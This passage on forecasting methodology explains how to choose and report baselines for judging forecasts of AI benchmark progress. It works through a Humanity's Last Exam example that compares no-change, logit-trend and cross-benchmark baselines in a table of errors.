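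Choosing the hardest baseline after the results are in is unfair to the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster and three baselines are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each misses by 8.0 points on average. The best of the three baselines on each question misses by an average of only 3.3, so the forecaster's skill score against it is about −1.4 (own calculation). The baseline that is hardest to beat over a long record is probably a good one, but the hardest to beat on a single question may only have been lucky.

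*Quantifying the Risk–Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) deliberately uses this kind of hindsight. Its Edge Ratio compares a model at every date with whichever alternative did best on that date. This is a good way to find models that contribute something no other model does, but it is far too strict as a test of basic skill, because an excellent forecaster could do worse than the luckiest alternative on nearly every date.

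The fair choice for the strongest baseline is the rule that looked strongest beforehand. Islam and Mohammed found that their company's practice of choosing forecasting methods by their past errors achieved 55% of the improvement that choosing with hindsight would have brought, and 64.7% on the retail data. Someone who selects a baseline by backtest can therefore expect a clearly better one, though not the best.

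Strong baselines also tempt people to keep improving them. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes a simple method for estimating current case numbers from incomplete reports. An early version was competitive with more complex methods despite a bug in its code. The study's version should do better, and adjustments for the day of the week and for the amount of past data brought modest further gains. Such improvements are good for public health, but at some point the baseline becomes another competing model. Losing to it then reflects the skill of its builders as much as that of the forecaster, and a skill score of 0.2 against this year's version can't be compared with 0.2 against last year's.

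Under *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a reporting guideline for epidemic forecasts, researchers should justify their choice of comparison. If a published model has clearly beaten simpler ones on the same kind of target, they should use that model where possible. This works best when the model is kept as published, so that its builders can't tune it during the evaluation.

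Researchers can avoid choosing a single baseline by reporting several. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that its scores depend on its baseline and that the right choice isn't obvious. The study of Germany and Poland used three baselines of varying complexity. For an AI benchmark, beating a no-change baseline shows that the forecaster expected progress. Researchers also need a trend baseline to show whether the forecaster judged the pace of that progress better than a formula did.

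The objection is that forecasters will quote whichever comparison suits them. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) studies how choosing datasets selectively can make a favored method look good. With baselines, even a mediocre forecaster will often have a favorable comparison to quote. In the example with three equally good baselines, the forecaster beats at least one of them 75% of the time but all three only 25% of the time (own calculation). Critics can likewise quote only a baseline that beat the forecaster.

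An evaluation should name one main baseline in advance and always publish the others next to it. Publishing only one hides the choice among baselines from readers. The main baseline should be the strongest rule that a stranger can reproduce from a page of instructions. For most benchmarks, that is some form of continued trend.

### One question, three baselines

Suppose the question is "What will be the highest score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam by December 31, 2027?" The starting score here is the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. An evaluator would first check whether another developer has reported a higher one, and then record the following:

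- **The test.** This is the original exam with 2,500 questions, not the later HLE-Diamond.
- **The conditions.** The question allows tools and one attempt per question. It should also say whether developers' own results count, and whether unreleased models do.
- **The data.** The evaluator saves every score in the series, with its date and a copy of the page.
- **The cap.** If experts have published an estimate of the share of faulty questions, the evaluator writes it down now and uses it in every trend formula. The calculations below assume a cap of 100%.
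- **The way out.** Artificial Analysis already lists the original exam among its legacy tests. If developers stop reporting scores, the record will freeze and the no-change forecast will look brilliant. One solution is to cancel the question unless at least two leading developers publish a score in the second half of 2027.

The first baseline is no change, or 74.2%.

The second baseline, which is the main one, extends the exam's own trend on the logit scale. The best score with tools was 64.7% in April 2026. In logits, the record rose from 0.61 to 1.06, a gain of 0.45 in the 208 days from mid-April to November 9. At the same pace, it would gain another 0.90 in the 417 days to the end of 2027, reaching 1.96, or 87.6%. Moving the first date to the beginning or end of April changes the forecast by less than a percentage point.

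Two scores are little evidence for a trend, but extrapolating from the longer history works worse. From the launch to April 2026, the record without tools rose by about 2.1 logits a year. Continuing at that pace from 64.7% would have given 86% for November, which is 12 points too high. It is fair to reject the older pace on this evidence because nobody knows the 2027 result yet.

The third baseline uses the rate of progress on other benchmarks. The four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, with their corrected starting scores, gained between 0.78 and 1.94 logits a year up to the end of 2025, with a median of 1.34. At the median rate, the exam score would rise by 1.53 logits over 417 days, from 1.06 to 2.59, or 93.0%. Four benchmarks are too few, and the forecast depends on which ones are included. Without OSWorld, whose maintainers changed most of its tasks during the period, it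 would be 89.5%. A real protocol should include every benchmark that meets a written criterion. (All figures are own calculations.)

Each baseline also needs an interval based on its past errors on other benchmarks. Suppose the trend rule's errors over about 14 months had a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. Its 80% interval would then run from 72% to 95%, with the lower end raised to the current record of 74.2% (own calculation). If forecasters may update their forecasts every quarter, the evaluator recomputes all three baselines on the same days.

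The last step is the report. The next table shows each forecast's error, in points, for two possible results. It includes an invented forecaster who predicted 90%.

| Forecast | Predicts | Error if the result is 82% | Error if the result is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 90% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| No change | 74.2% | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Exam's own trend (main baseline) | 87.6% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Pace of other benchmarks | 93.0% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

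If the result is 82%, the forecaster could truthfully claim to have beaten a trend baseline, the pace of other benchmarks, but the main baseline would be closer by 2.4 points and no change would also be slightly closer. If the result is 92%, the forecaster beats the main baseline by 2.4 points and loses to the pace of other benchmarks by one. Whatever the outcome, the report should give all four errors in the same order, along with a score for the full probability distributions. For the second result, it might read: "The forecast missed by 2.0 points. The main baseline missed by 4.4, no change by 17.8 and the pace of other benchmarks by 1.0. This is one result on one benchmark."
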